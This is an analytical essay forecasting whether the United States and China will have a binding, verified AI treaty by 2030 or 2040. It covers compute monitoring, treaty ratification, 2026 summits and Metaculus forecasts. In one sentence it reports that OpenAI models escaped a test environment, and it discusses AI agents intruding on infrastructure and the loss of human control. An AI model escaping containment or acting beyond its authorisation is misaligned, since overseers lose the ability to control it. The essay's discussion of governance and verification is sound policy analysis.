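# The chances of a binding, verified international agreement on AI by 2030 and 2040

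## What would have to be signed, and what the terms mean

A binding, verified international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a treaty or other instrument with the force of international law. States would accept limits on AI development or open it to monitoring, and each would have a way to catch the others cheating. No such agreement exists. The nearest models are the nuclear arms control treaties of the Cold War. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026), an Oxford researcher on AI agreements, names two dangers that might justify something similar for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human): a permanent loss of human control, and a decisive military advantage for the state that controls it. He adds that nobody knows how likely either is. Whether the main AI powers will have an agreement by the end of 2030 or 2040 depends a good deal on what counts as one.

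### Chips, data centres and training runs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers create each one in a training run, a long calculation in which thousands of specialised chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its output fits the training data. The chips sit in data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, compares the power consumption of these sites to that of small cities, and its *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. "Compute" means both the chips and the calculations they carry out.

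The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. A developer who ran the whole site for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at a third of that speed would use roughly 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty that capped training would probably set its ceiling in FLOP. This measures the computation used in training, not the model's ability, and better algorithms get more ability from the same computation. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of the most powerful systems, describes training compute in the *Summary* of its verification research as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

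Most of this hardware is in two countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a measure based on an Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. No other country is close behind China. China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. The high end of that range is more than five times the low end, which suggests that chips would be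 hard to count under a treaty once they had crossed a border.

### From negotiation to entry into force

In international law, a treaty is any agreement between states that they intend to have legal effect (Kirgis 1997, *International Agreements and U.S. Law*). Diplomats negotiate the text and representatives sign it, but signature alone does not usually create the full obligation. Each state then formally accepts the treaty by ratifying it. Most modern treaties also require the parties to exchange their instruments of ratification or deposit them with an agreed keeper (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, a report for the US Congress). The obligations begin when the treaty enters into force.

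In the United States, the hard part is getting a treaty through the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of Congress, senators may first amend the text, then vote on a resolution of ratification rather than on the treaty itself. The resolution needs two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 attend, 34 can block it. If it passes, the President may ratify the treaty, but only by accepting any conditions the Senate has attached. Changes to the text also need the other parties' agreement, so a Senate amendment to an AI treaty would require American negotiators to reopen talks with China. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification.

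Presidents use executive agreements far more often than treaties that need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that executive agreements make up more than 90% of US international agreements. They also bind the country under international law. Some rest on ordinary legislation passed by both houses of Congress, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did. Others rest on an earlier treaty or on the President's constitutional powers alone.

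It is unclear which legal route an AI agreement would take. Arms control agreements have traditionally gone to the Senate as treaties, and a 1961 statute, as amended, generally bars the executive from agreeing to limit American forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without either a treaty or further legislation. Both houses of Congress used legislation to approve the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union, a five-year agreement on strategic missiles. Nobody has settled whether a warehouse of commercial chips is an armament, and according to Mulligan, the courts have never laid down which agreements must go to the Senate. Even a President who acted alone would probably need Congress to pass a law afterwards requiring companies to admit inspectors, because much of the hardware is privately owned. The Senate's two-thirds rule is therefore a barrier to only one form of agreement,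 and a forecast that treated it as a barrier to all of them would be too low.

A declaration or joint statement on AI would not be a binding agreement if it created only political commitments. The Helsinki Accords, which 35 nations signed in 1975, are an example. Their commitments on territory and human rights carried political weight but created no legal obligation.

### Verification from outside and inside

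*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. For a forecast, verification has to mean a check that does not rely on the inspected state's own account. Transparency falls short of that because governments and companies choose what they publish. A duty to report every large training run also falls short, because someone still has to check whether the reports are complete. Enforcement comes after verification, when the other parties decide how to respond to a breach.

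A local dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows the difference between verification and enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. In spring 2025, photographs from a plane hired by critics showed 35. After public complaints, the company began dismantling the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs were verification because they established the number without anyone having to trust xAI's figure, and the count would have been just as accurate if nobody had complained. The complaints were a rough form of enforcement.

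National technical means are methods a state can use to collect evidence without the other side's help, such as satellites and signals intelligence. On-site inspection puts foreign or international inspectors inside the facility. MIRI suggests that in a data centre they would count chips, check them for tampering, audit security and install cameras for continuous monitoring. Harack and colleagues use a broader term, cooperative verification, for any check that needs the active help of the state being checked. This includes on-site inspection, as well as software that both sides have examined and devices attached to the chips.

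Satellites are good at finding large data centres, mainly because of the cooling equipment. Billions of dollars' worth of hardware would overheat without enormous chillers, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes as hard to hide. At Horinger, Epoch's analysts dated the first land clearing to October 2023. They judged one building operational in June 2025 from the coloured blurs that spinning fans leave on an image, and later checked for water vapour over the cooling towers and cars parked outside. By August 2026 they estimated the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

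Besides photographs, the analysts relied heavily on company disclosures, the availability of Huawei's chips and a reported occupancy rate for the racks to reach that last figure. A government trying to cheat would not report any of these honestly. Estimates from imagery alone have wide margins. At Colossus, which had a published capacity of 300 megawatts, estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500. The Federation of American Scientists also cautions that analysts may fail to identify a data centre if they don't already know where it is, and that smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings.

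It is even harder to tell from outside what the chips are computing. A satellite photograph can show a missile silo, which a treaty can limit directly, but it can show only the building where a forbidden computation might run. Epoch AI points out that developers may use the same site to experiment, train models and serve customers, and most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. A data centre would therefore look much the same during an illegal training run as on any other busy day. Power use and network traffic reveal something about the type of work, but MIRI expects outside monitoring to improve greatly only after verifiers have had temporary access to sample workloads from the site. Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods are of limited use for checking rules about computation.

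A treaty might avoid the problem by limiting only what can be seen from above, such as the number of large data centres or their power supply. But a party that wanted to cheat would then spread the work over many small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split a training run this way with very little loss of efficiency. If that holds, a limit on large data centres would be easy to evade, even though it would be easy to check.

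### The four-part test

An agreement counts for the forecast if it meets all of these requirements:

1. It binds both the United States and China under international law.
2. It limits AI development or subjects it to monitoring.
3. It provides verification able to reveal a significant violation in time for the other side to respond.
4. It is in force by 31 December 2030 for the nearer forecast, or by 31 December 2040 for the later one.

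Dropping a requirement can only raise the probability, because every agreement that passed the full test would still pass, and others would too. If, for illustration, an agreement has an even chance of meeting each requirement once it has met those above it on the list, its chance of meeting all four is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 6.25%. Without the entry-into-force requirement, that doubles to 12.5%. Two forecasters who agree about what is likely to happen can therefore publish very different numbers because they use different requirements.

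The main reason for naming the United States and China is that they have received over four-fifths of the compute added since 2022. A treaty among middle-sized powers would be much easier to conclude, but it would leave both out. A treaty that bound only one of them would require it to hold back while its main rival carried on.

The requirement about AI development excludes worthwhile agreements about other things. Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five types: transferring knowledge, transferring resources, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating development and deployment. They think states could already verify a pooled project, and could share knowledge of AI risks within political limits. States cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but the group expects this to become possible after five years of serious effort. If any AI agreement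 counted, the forecast would therefore mostly reflect the easier types. The five-year estimate is loose, since the same report elsewhere says "a few years". Five years from the report's publication in July 2025 would be mid-2030, but in April 2026 Harack was still urging that serious efforts begin. Monitoring without a cap satisfies the requirement, so two governments would meet it if they declared their large training runs and let each other check the declarations, even if neither gave up any runs.

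Without the verification requirement, a bare promise would be enough, and a government that expects to train in secret could easily make one. A "significant" violation means something like a training run far above the agreed ceiling, or a hidden data centre able to carry one out, rather than late paperwork or miscounted racks. Detecting a violation "in time" is harder for AI than it was for missiles, which take years to build in numbers. A training run might last 100 days, and it produces a file that its owner can copy. Inspectors who took a year to piece the evidence together would be too late to prevent the breach. An agreement without penalties can still pass the test, provided the other side learns of a violation early enough to act, if only by withdrawing and resuming its own work.

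The agreement must enter into force, because governments sometimes sign treaties that they never ratify. A successful summit would therefore not be enough on its own. To meet the 2030 date, governments have about four years from the end of 2026 to negotiate, sign and ratify an agreement. A temporary agreement counts, such as the 1972 US-Soviet interim agreement on strategic arms.

These terms can be applied to three older treaties by substituting each treaty's parties and weapons for the United States, China and AI. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding and in force, but it does not meet the terms because it has no verification system. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but it does not meet them because it has never entered into force. The United States and China are among the states that signed it but did not ratify it. The Intermediate-Range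 Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 meets the formal requirements, since the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles under it and admitted each other's inspectors.

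## What governments had agreed on AI by December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had agreed to one European-led convention on AI, a few understandings between the United States and China, and some declarations and voluntary pledges. None of these resembles the INF Treaty, and all fail the first requirement of the four-part test because none binds both countries under international law.

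| Commitment | Binds the US and China? | Limits or monitors AI development? | Verification? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | No. The US signed without ratifying, and China has not signed | Barely. It leaves out most research before release | No. Parties report on themselves | Needs five ratifications |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No. A political commitment | No. Talks and notifications | No. Each side relies on the other's word | Not a treaty |
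| White House accord (September 2026) | No. A pledge by six US companies | Internal controls at the companies | Company auditors, with no role for another state | Voluntary |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions (November 2026) | No. In no published statement | No. It concerns military use | No | Not a treaty |
| Paris Call for AI Security | No. A set of principles | None reported | None reported | Not a treaty |
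| Bridgetown call (2026) | No. A request for talks | Not yet | Not yet | No text |

### The European convention

The only treaty in the table is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The Biden administration signed the convention on the first day, but the United States has not ratified it. China took no part in the drafting. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. More European ratifications would not help it pass the test, because they would not bind the United States or China, which hold most of the world's AI chips.

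The convention's content is also a poor fit. Parties must make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and assess the risks. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems that developers have not yet released, and states need not apply it to national security. A frontier training run would therefore fall largely outside it. Parties report to one another on what they have done, which provides transparency but not verification.

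### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. The present dialogue began in September 2026, during trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American one, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. A few days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

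The two governments described the outcome in similar terms but used different names for the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", or SI, and said that both sides had agreed to use that name. The Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI".

Neither announcement settled how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an incident (for example, as a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash) and who would staff each end of the channel. Two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*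 reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore such a mechanism, but that its scope and operation were still unclear.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that a working channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold above which one notifies the other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. A likely trigger for notification would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Triolo added that the channel would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information it carried.

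A channel like this could be very useful if, for example, an American company's agents got into a Chinese power network by accident. The Chinese government would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and a call from Washington might prevent retaliation. But the call would be the American government's own account, so it would not count as verification. The channel deals with accidents that both sides want to contain, so a treaty would also need a way to uncover anything a government was hiding.

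The two governments set the second round of the dialogue for 27 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said on 10 November that the American aims were to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command". *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on people involved in the negotiations and set out a more detailed Chinese agenda with three aims. The first was to agree how to grade AI risks, since the two sides cannot coordinate if they mean different things by a major risk or a severe loss of control. The second was to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. The third was for China to have a full part in international discussion of AI, along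 with more countries.

The second aim comes nearest to an obligation, because it includes consequences for failing to report. Even a round that achieved everything on both lists would have produced only shared definitions, a reporting duty and an exchange of testing methods, and it would fail the test because nobody could check whether the reports were complete. The definitions might matter more in the long run, since a treaty could hardly forbid dangerous systems unless the parties had agreed which ones were dangerous. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the talks also cover what developers must do before they release a system. Rules on that would at least cover part of development itself.

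### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways in that interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign.

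No published text shows which he meant. VOA reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination so that AI always stays under human control, which is a broader and vaguer idea. States can in principle bind themselves orally, but only if they intend to, and neither government has said that it did. Joe Biden and Xi went a little further in November 2024, when the White House included in its written account that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though that was also a political statement.

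The Shenzhen understanding would fail the rest of the test even if both countries wrote it down and ratified it. It concerns how armed forces use AI and doesn't limit what companies or governments may build. It would also be very hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but it can't show who approved a launch or how long that officer spent reading the machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on the machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions humans must make. An army could then have a human approve every decision while software effectively made most of them.

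### Pledges and calls

Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Unlike the other American commitments, it includes a form of checking, but an auditor chosen under an American arrangement would give Beijing little reason for confidence. The accord might still help a treaty indirectly, because companies used to outside auditors already keep the kind of records a foreign inspector would ask for.

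French President Emmanuel Macron said in a video message reported by dpa-AFX that 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders from the AI field back the Paris Call for AI Security. Company executives cannot be parties to a treaty, and Macron described the call as a set of principles. He suggested making access to markets conditional on agreeing to them, which would give a company that wanted European customers a commercial reason to comply, whatever its own government thought. This could influence American firms, but it would have much less effect on a military programme or a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home.

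Macron's message was for a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, hosted by the United Nations and the Barbadian government. At its close António Guterres, in his last weeks as UN Secretary-General, called on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He also said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. A framework would still depend on those two countries even if most UN members supported it.

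### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration opposes international bodies that could regulate AI. In September it hosted a G20 meeting in North Carolina and pressed the other governments not to create new institutions to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada planned to argue instead for a balance between innovation and public safety. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and would not permit rules that destroy the technology's potential. His main reason is competition. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent considers American laboratories' lead the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

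The incident channel is compatible with this, because a channel between two governments creates no institution and leaves American companies free to train what they like. Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that "we have to watch it" and "we have to be careful". His administration seems to object more to outside rules than to talking about danger, and a treaty with inspectors would be the most intrusive of those rules. He might conceivably accept a bilateral deal that he had negotiated himself and could present as a win, but nothing he has said about AI goes that far.

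Beijing is publicly more open to agreements. Xi wants coordination on safety, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on 13 November for more dialogue and cooperation on AI, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). In the same remarks, Wang opposed what China regards as the overuse of security arguments and the politicising of such exchanges. Calling for cooperation is easier for the country that is behind. China gains standing from talks between equals and would like fewer American restrictions, and it can make a general call for human control without giving anything up. China has not offered, in any reported statement, to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

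Most of the analysts quoted around the two summits expect little more than this. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He thinks neither country wants to stop, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that summits are unlikely to change the relationship in substance, because the United States has already chosen strategic competition.

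The talks can also be read more hopefully. Chan thinks Trump would not have approved them without his confidence in the American lead. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University sees a conversation about risk as the realistic first step, and Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks a modest agreement could become a foundation for later ones. The Chinese commentary on the November agenda found people on both sides more optimistic than a few months earlier. One of them, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that his state could build trust first while Washington moved slowly, though the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

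McGuire, Chan and Zhu agree despite their different political loyalties, which is fairly strong evidence about the next year or two. Their agreement is much weaker evidence about 2040, because they are describing two particular leaders and an American lead that may not last, and because "the foreseeable future" is a short time in AI.

### The chip rules of November

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new export rules on AI chips. Earlier controls had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them remotely in data centres in other countries. The new rules are meant to prevent this. China may still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few while they try to develop their own hardware.

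China threatened countermeasures the next day. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that both the foreign and commerce ministries objected. China could retaliate by restricting exports of minerals used to make electronics. Its suspension of an export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire in late November, and the wider trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

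Besides causing bad feeling, the US export rules make it harder to find a limit on AI that both governments would regard as fair. The rules are meant to keep China behind in compute, and the United States is trying to widen the gap, so any limit would raise the question of whether it preserved that gap. China would be accepting a permanent disadvantage if a treaty froze each country's stock of chips at present levels. If the treaty instead set the same ceiling on training runs for everyone, it would restrict the United States first and give up the advantage that the export rules exist to protect.

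Export controls also discourage China from declaring its chips honestly, as inspectors would need it to do. Hundreds of thousands of chips may have been smuggled in, and a truthful declaration would reveal to the Commerce Department which of its controls had failed. The new rules could also make monitoring harder if they lead Chinese developers who rent American chips in third countries to switch to Chinese chips in China. Owners of the rented chips can keep records and may be willing to share them, so outsiders would probably learn less after the switch.

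Bessent denies that there is a conflict, and told CNBC that competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions. Events have so far supported him. The Shenzhen summit went ahead, and in its account of the meeting China called for cooperation on AI safety without mentioning chips. But Bessent's department helped draft the restrictions, and he also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. Talks that require nothing of either side can continue despite a dispute over chips, but an agreement about chips would have to resolve that dispute.

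Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says it is very important for China to stop the spiral of new restrictions. If so, the United States could also offer restraint on chip controls in return for limits on AI or inspections. Such a deal would struggle to win support in the United States. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress, which convenes in January, to press for stricter chip controls. Some Democrats also want limits on AI itself, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. The American politicians who most want limits on AI may therefore belong to the party least willing to offer restraint on chip controls to get them.

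### Britain's plan for Manchester

Britain is making the most ambitious attempt at a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of 19 large economies plus the European Union and the African Union, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI when he hosts its leaders on 27 and 28 November 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September he presented Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations with Washington, Beijing and Brussels.

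10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should benefit from AI, and bad actors should not have access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

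Of anything in these plans, the guardrail on independent experts comes closest to verification, but it involves experts checking companies, and a treaty would need states to be able to check each other. A British institute can test an American model if the company agrees, but that kind of arrangement would not let it search for a training run that the US or Chinese government wanted to keep secret.

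The plan also faces ordinary diplomatic obstacles. According to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, some British officials imagine starting with technical standards that AI companies would largely police themselves and then seeking a formal global agreement. The United States, China or both would probably resist that agreement. One Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knows what Britain wants from the G20. Andrew Strait, who worked at the institute until August, expects full standards to take years to develop.

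The G20 summit in Miami was unlikely to change this. The US government had narrowed the G20's agenda and planned no separate session on AI. British officials intended to raise their four ideas in private. Trump and Xi were expected to hold their fourth meeting since May. Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, expects the outline of the 2027 agreement to take shape at preparatory meetings between December and March.

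Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the leaders adopt a compact on schedule, it will probably be a political statement, because the G20 has no power to compel its members. That would leave about three years and one month to turn it into a treaty, ratify it and bring it into force by the end of 2030. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so his successor would be in office for less than two years of that period.

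### The missing parts

A treaty would pass the test only if both countries meant its text to be legally binding. Neither government has said it is negotiating such a treaty, and the announced subjects of their dialogue are definitions, incident reports and testing methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a draft agreement, but it cannot commit any state to it.

A binding, verified agreement would also need to limit AI development or require its parties to open development to monitoring. The United States and China have talked about what to do when an AI system acts in unintended ways and who should give orders in a war. Neither has publicly offered the other a limit on training runs, a count of its chips or advance notice of large runs. Advance notice would be the easiest to offer, because neither side would have to cancel anything.

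Governments are further from agreeing on verification than on any other part of a binding agreement. The September agreement includes no inspectors and no procedure for questioning a report that looks false. The two governments have not yet settled what counts as an incident, and verification would also require them to agree on who may enter a data centre, what inspectors may measure there and how to protect the owner's secrets.

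## Published forecasts and what their questions asked

No published forecast covers an agreement that meets all four parts of the test. The closest ones cover either a treaty between the United States and China that need not be verified or a verified deal with no fixed date. Others cover a pause in AI development or a new international body. These forecasts are still useful if the reader allows for how their questions differ from the test.

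### Two questions about a US–China treaty

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and forecast future events. It combines their probabilities into a single community prediction. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* opened on 12 March 2024 and covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". Another Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, covers the same kind of treaty but requires only that the two countries sign it before a given year.

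| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed before | December 2024 | – | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Signed before | January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signed before | Autumn 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Party to | October 2024 | – | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to | July 2025 | – | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to | October 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | – |

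At the end of 2024, Metaculus forecasters thought the two countries would probably sign a treaty before 2035. The autumn 2025 forecasts in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* are much lower and reach 50% only for 2040. Metaculus' forecast that both countries would be party to a treaty fell less. For 2030, it went from 20% in October 2024 to 16% a year later.

These figures predate the events of 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in the Hugging Face incident, which led to calls for the industry to slow down. Trump and Xi then opened their dialogue on AI, and the United States tightened its chip rules. Forecasters could reasonably have raised or lowered their estimates in response. The Standard's *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit* (2026) reported in September, the week before the two leaders met, that anything as ambitious as an agreement to slow development was likely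 out of reach.

The old figures also need a correction for time. Metaculus settled the 2025 part of the "party to" question on 1 January 2025, so the year named seems to mean its first day. The 16% for 2030 therefore covered a little over four years from October 2025. The period from December 2026 to the end of 2030 is about as long, so if the chance per year has stayed the same, 16% can serve as a present estimate for the end of 2030. The same reasoning applies to 2040.

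### Why the two answers differ

Part of the gap between the two questions is legal, because a country can sign a treaty without ratifying it. A government that signed in 2029 and ratified in 2031 would meet the deadline for the "signed" question but miss the one for "party to". A treaty that the two countries signed in 2027 and abandoned in 2029 would also count only as signed. In autumn 2025, the "party to" figure for 2030 was 16%, about three-fifths of the 26% "signed" figure. That difference would be a reasonable allowance for these possibilities.

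However, the law cannot explain the size of the earlier gap. At the end of 2024, the forecasts for 2040 were 70% for "signed" and 37% for "party to", a gap of 33 points. A year later the "signed" forecast had fallen to 50%, while the last available "party to" forecast, from July, had risen to 40%. Ratification had not become easier in the meantime, and growing pessimism among forecasters about relations between Washington and Beijing should have lowered both forecasts.

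Small crowds are a more likely explanation. Only 19 people had answered the "signed" question in January 2025, and 26 had by the autumn. With so few people, a few new or revised answers can shift the forecast a long way. Different people may also have answered the two questions, so the two forecasts need not be consistent. Differences of five or ten points between these forecasts are therefore weak evidence that opinion has changed.

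The "party to" question is the better starting point because it is closer to the requirement that an agreement bind both countries. Its forecasts have also been steadier.

### Allowing for verification

Neither question, as worded, mentions verification, so a bare promise or a duty to self-report could count. To get from any treaty to a verified one, the forecast has to be multiplied by the chance that a treaty would be verified if it existed:

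P(verified treaty) = P(treaty) × P(verified | treaty)

The vertical bar means "given". If the chance of a treaty is 16% and the chance that such a treaty would have adequate verification is 40%, the chance of a treaty with adequate verification is about 6%. The 40% is an assumption. Using 20% would give about 3%, and using 70% would give about 11%.

The estimate could be higher than 40% because the two governments distrust each other and the US Senate would be reluctant to approve a limit that China could secretly ignore. But a treaty without inspections would be quicker to negotiate, which matters a lot with only four years left. Some treaties with inspectors would also fail the test because they would reveal a serious violation too late.

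The last "party to" figure for 2040 is 40%, from July 2025. The figure for 2035 fell by a sixth over the next three months, and a similar fall would bring the 2040 figure down to about 33%. If the chance of verification is again 40%, the chance of a verified treaty is 13%, or 16% without the fall. But there is good reason to expect treaties concluded in the late 2030s to be verified more often, since governments would have had another decade to develop the equipment. If 60% of such treaties were verified, the 13% would rise to 20%.

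### Estimates that include verification

Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* forecasts something closer to a binding, verified agreement. Alvin Anestrand gives about a 15% chance that by 2030 the United States and China will sign an AI development treaty involving hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are security features in or around AI chips that can report or restrict what the chips do. He starts from Metaculus' older figure of 19% for any treaty and assumes that a treaty would very likely include these mechanisms.

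The 15% includes agreements that are not legally binding. Anestrand assigns perhaps ten of the fifteen points to these, because they would be faster to negotiate, which leaves about 5% for binding agreements. Even some of the binding ones might not pass the test. He thinks the mechanisms might not be ready when governments sign, in which case the text would provide for developing them and introducing them in stages. His estimate also excludes treaties that rely on human inspectors and ordinary cameras, which could pass without special hardware.

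Anestrand's 5% is close to the 6% above, but the two estimates aren't independent. Both start from Metaculus, and Anestrand moderates the Metaculus page that lists both treaty questions. The 16% may also be too high for a binding treaty, because the people answering the "party to" question may have counted non-binding agreements as treaties, as he does. If only a third of the 16% was for binding agreements, the chance of a binding treaty would be about 5%, or about 2% after the allowance for verification.

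Anestrand also shows how he arrives at 18% as his own answer to the "party to" question. He gives a 60% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, arrives by 2030. He thinks the chance of a treaty is 10% if it does, because the arrival of AGI could increase tensions and disrupt negotiations, and 30% if it doesn't:

(10% × 60%) + (30% × 40%) = 18%

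A reader who thinks AGI has only a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 can use that figure instead and get 24%. A reader who thinks AGI would frighten governments into a deal can swap the 10% chance of a treaty if AGI arrives with the 30% chance if it doesn't, which gives 22%. Neither change moves the total much. The total depends most on how likely a treaty is with and without AGI, and Anestrand has no data for that. He calls his method an "intuition-based weighting of various factors" and says it feels unreliable.

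In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). The deal delays superintelligence until 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

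Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these estimates imply about a 1.5–8% chance that it is both adopted and still working properly a decade later. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of the chance of adoption, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, so the range may be out of date.

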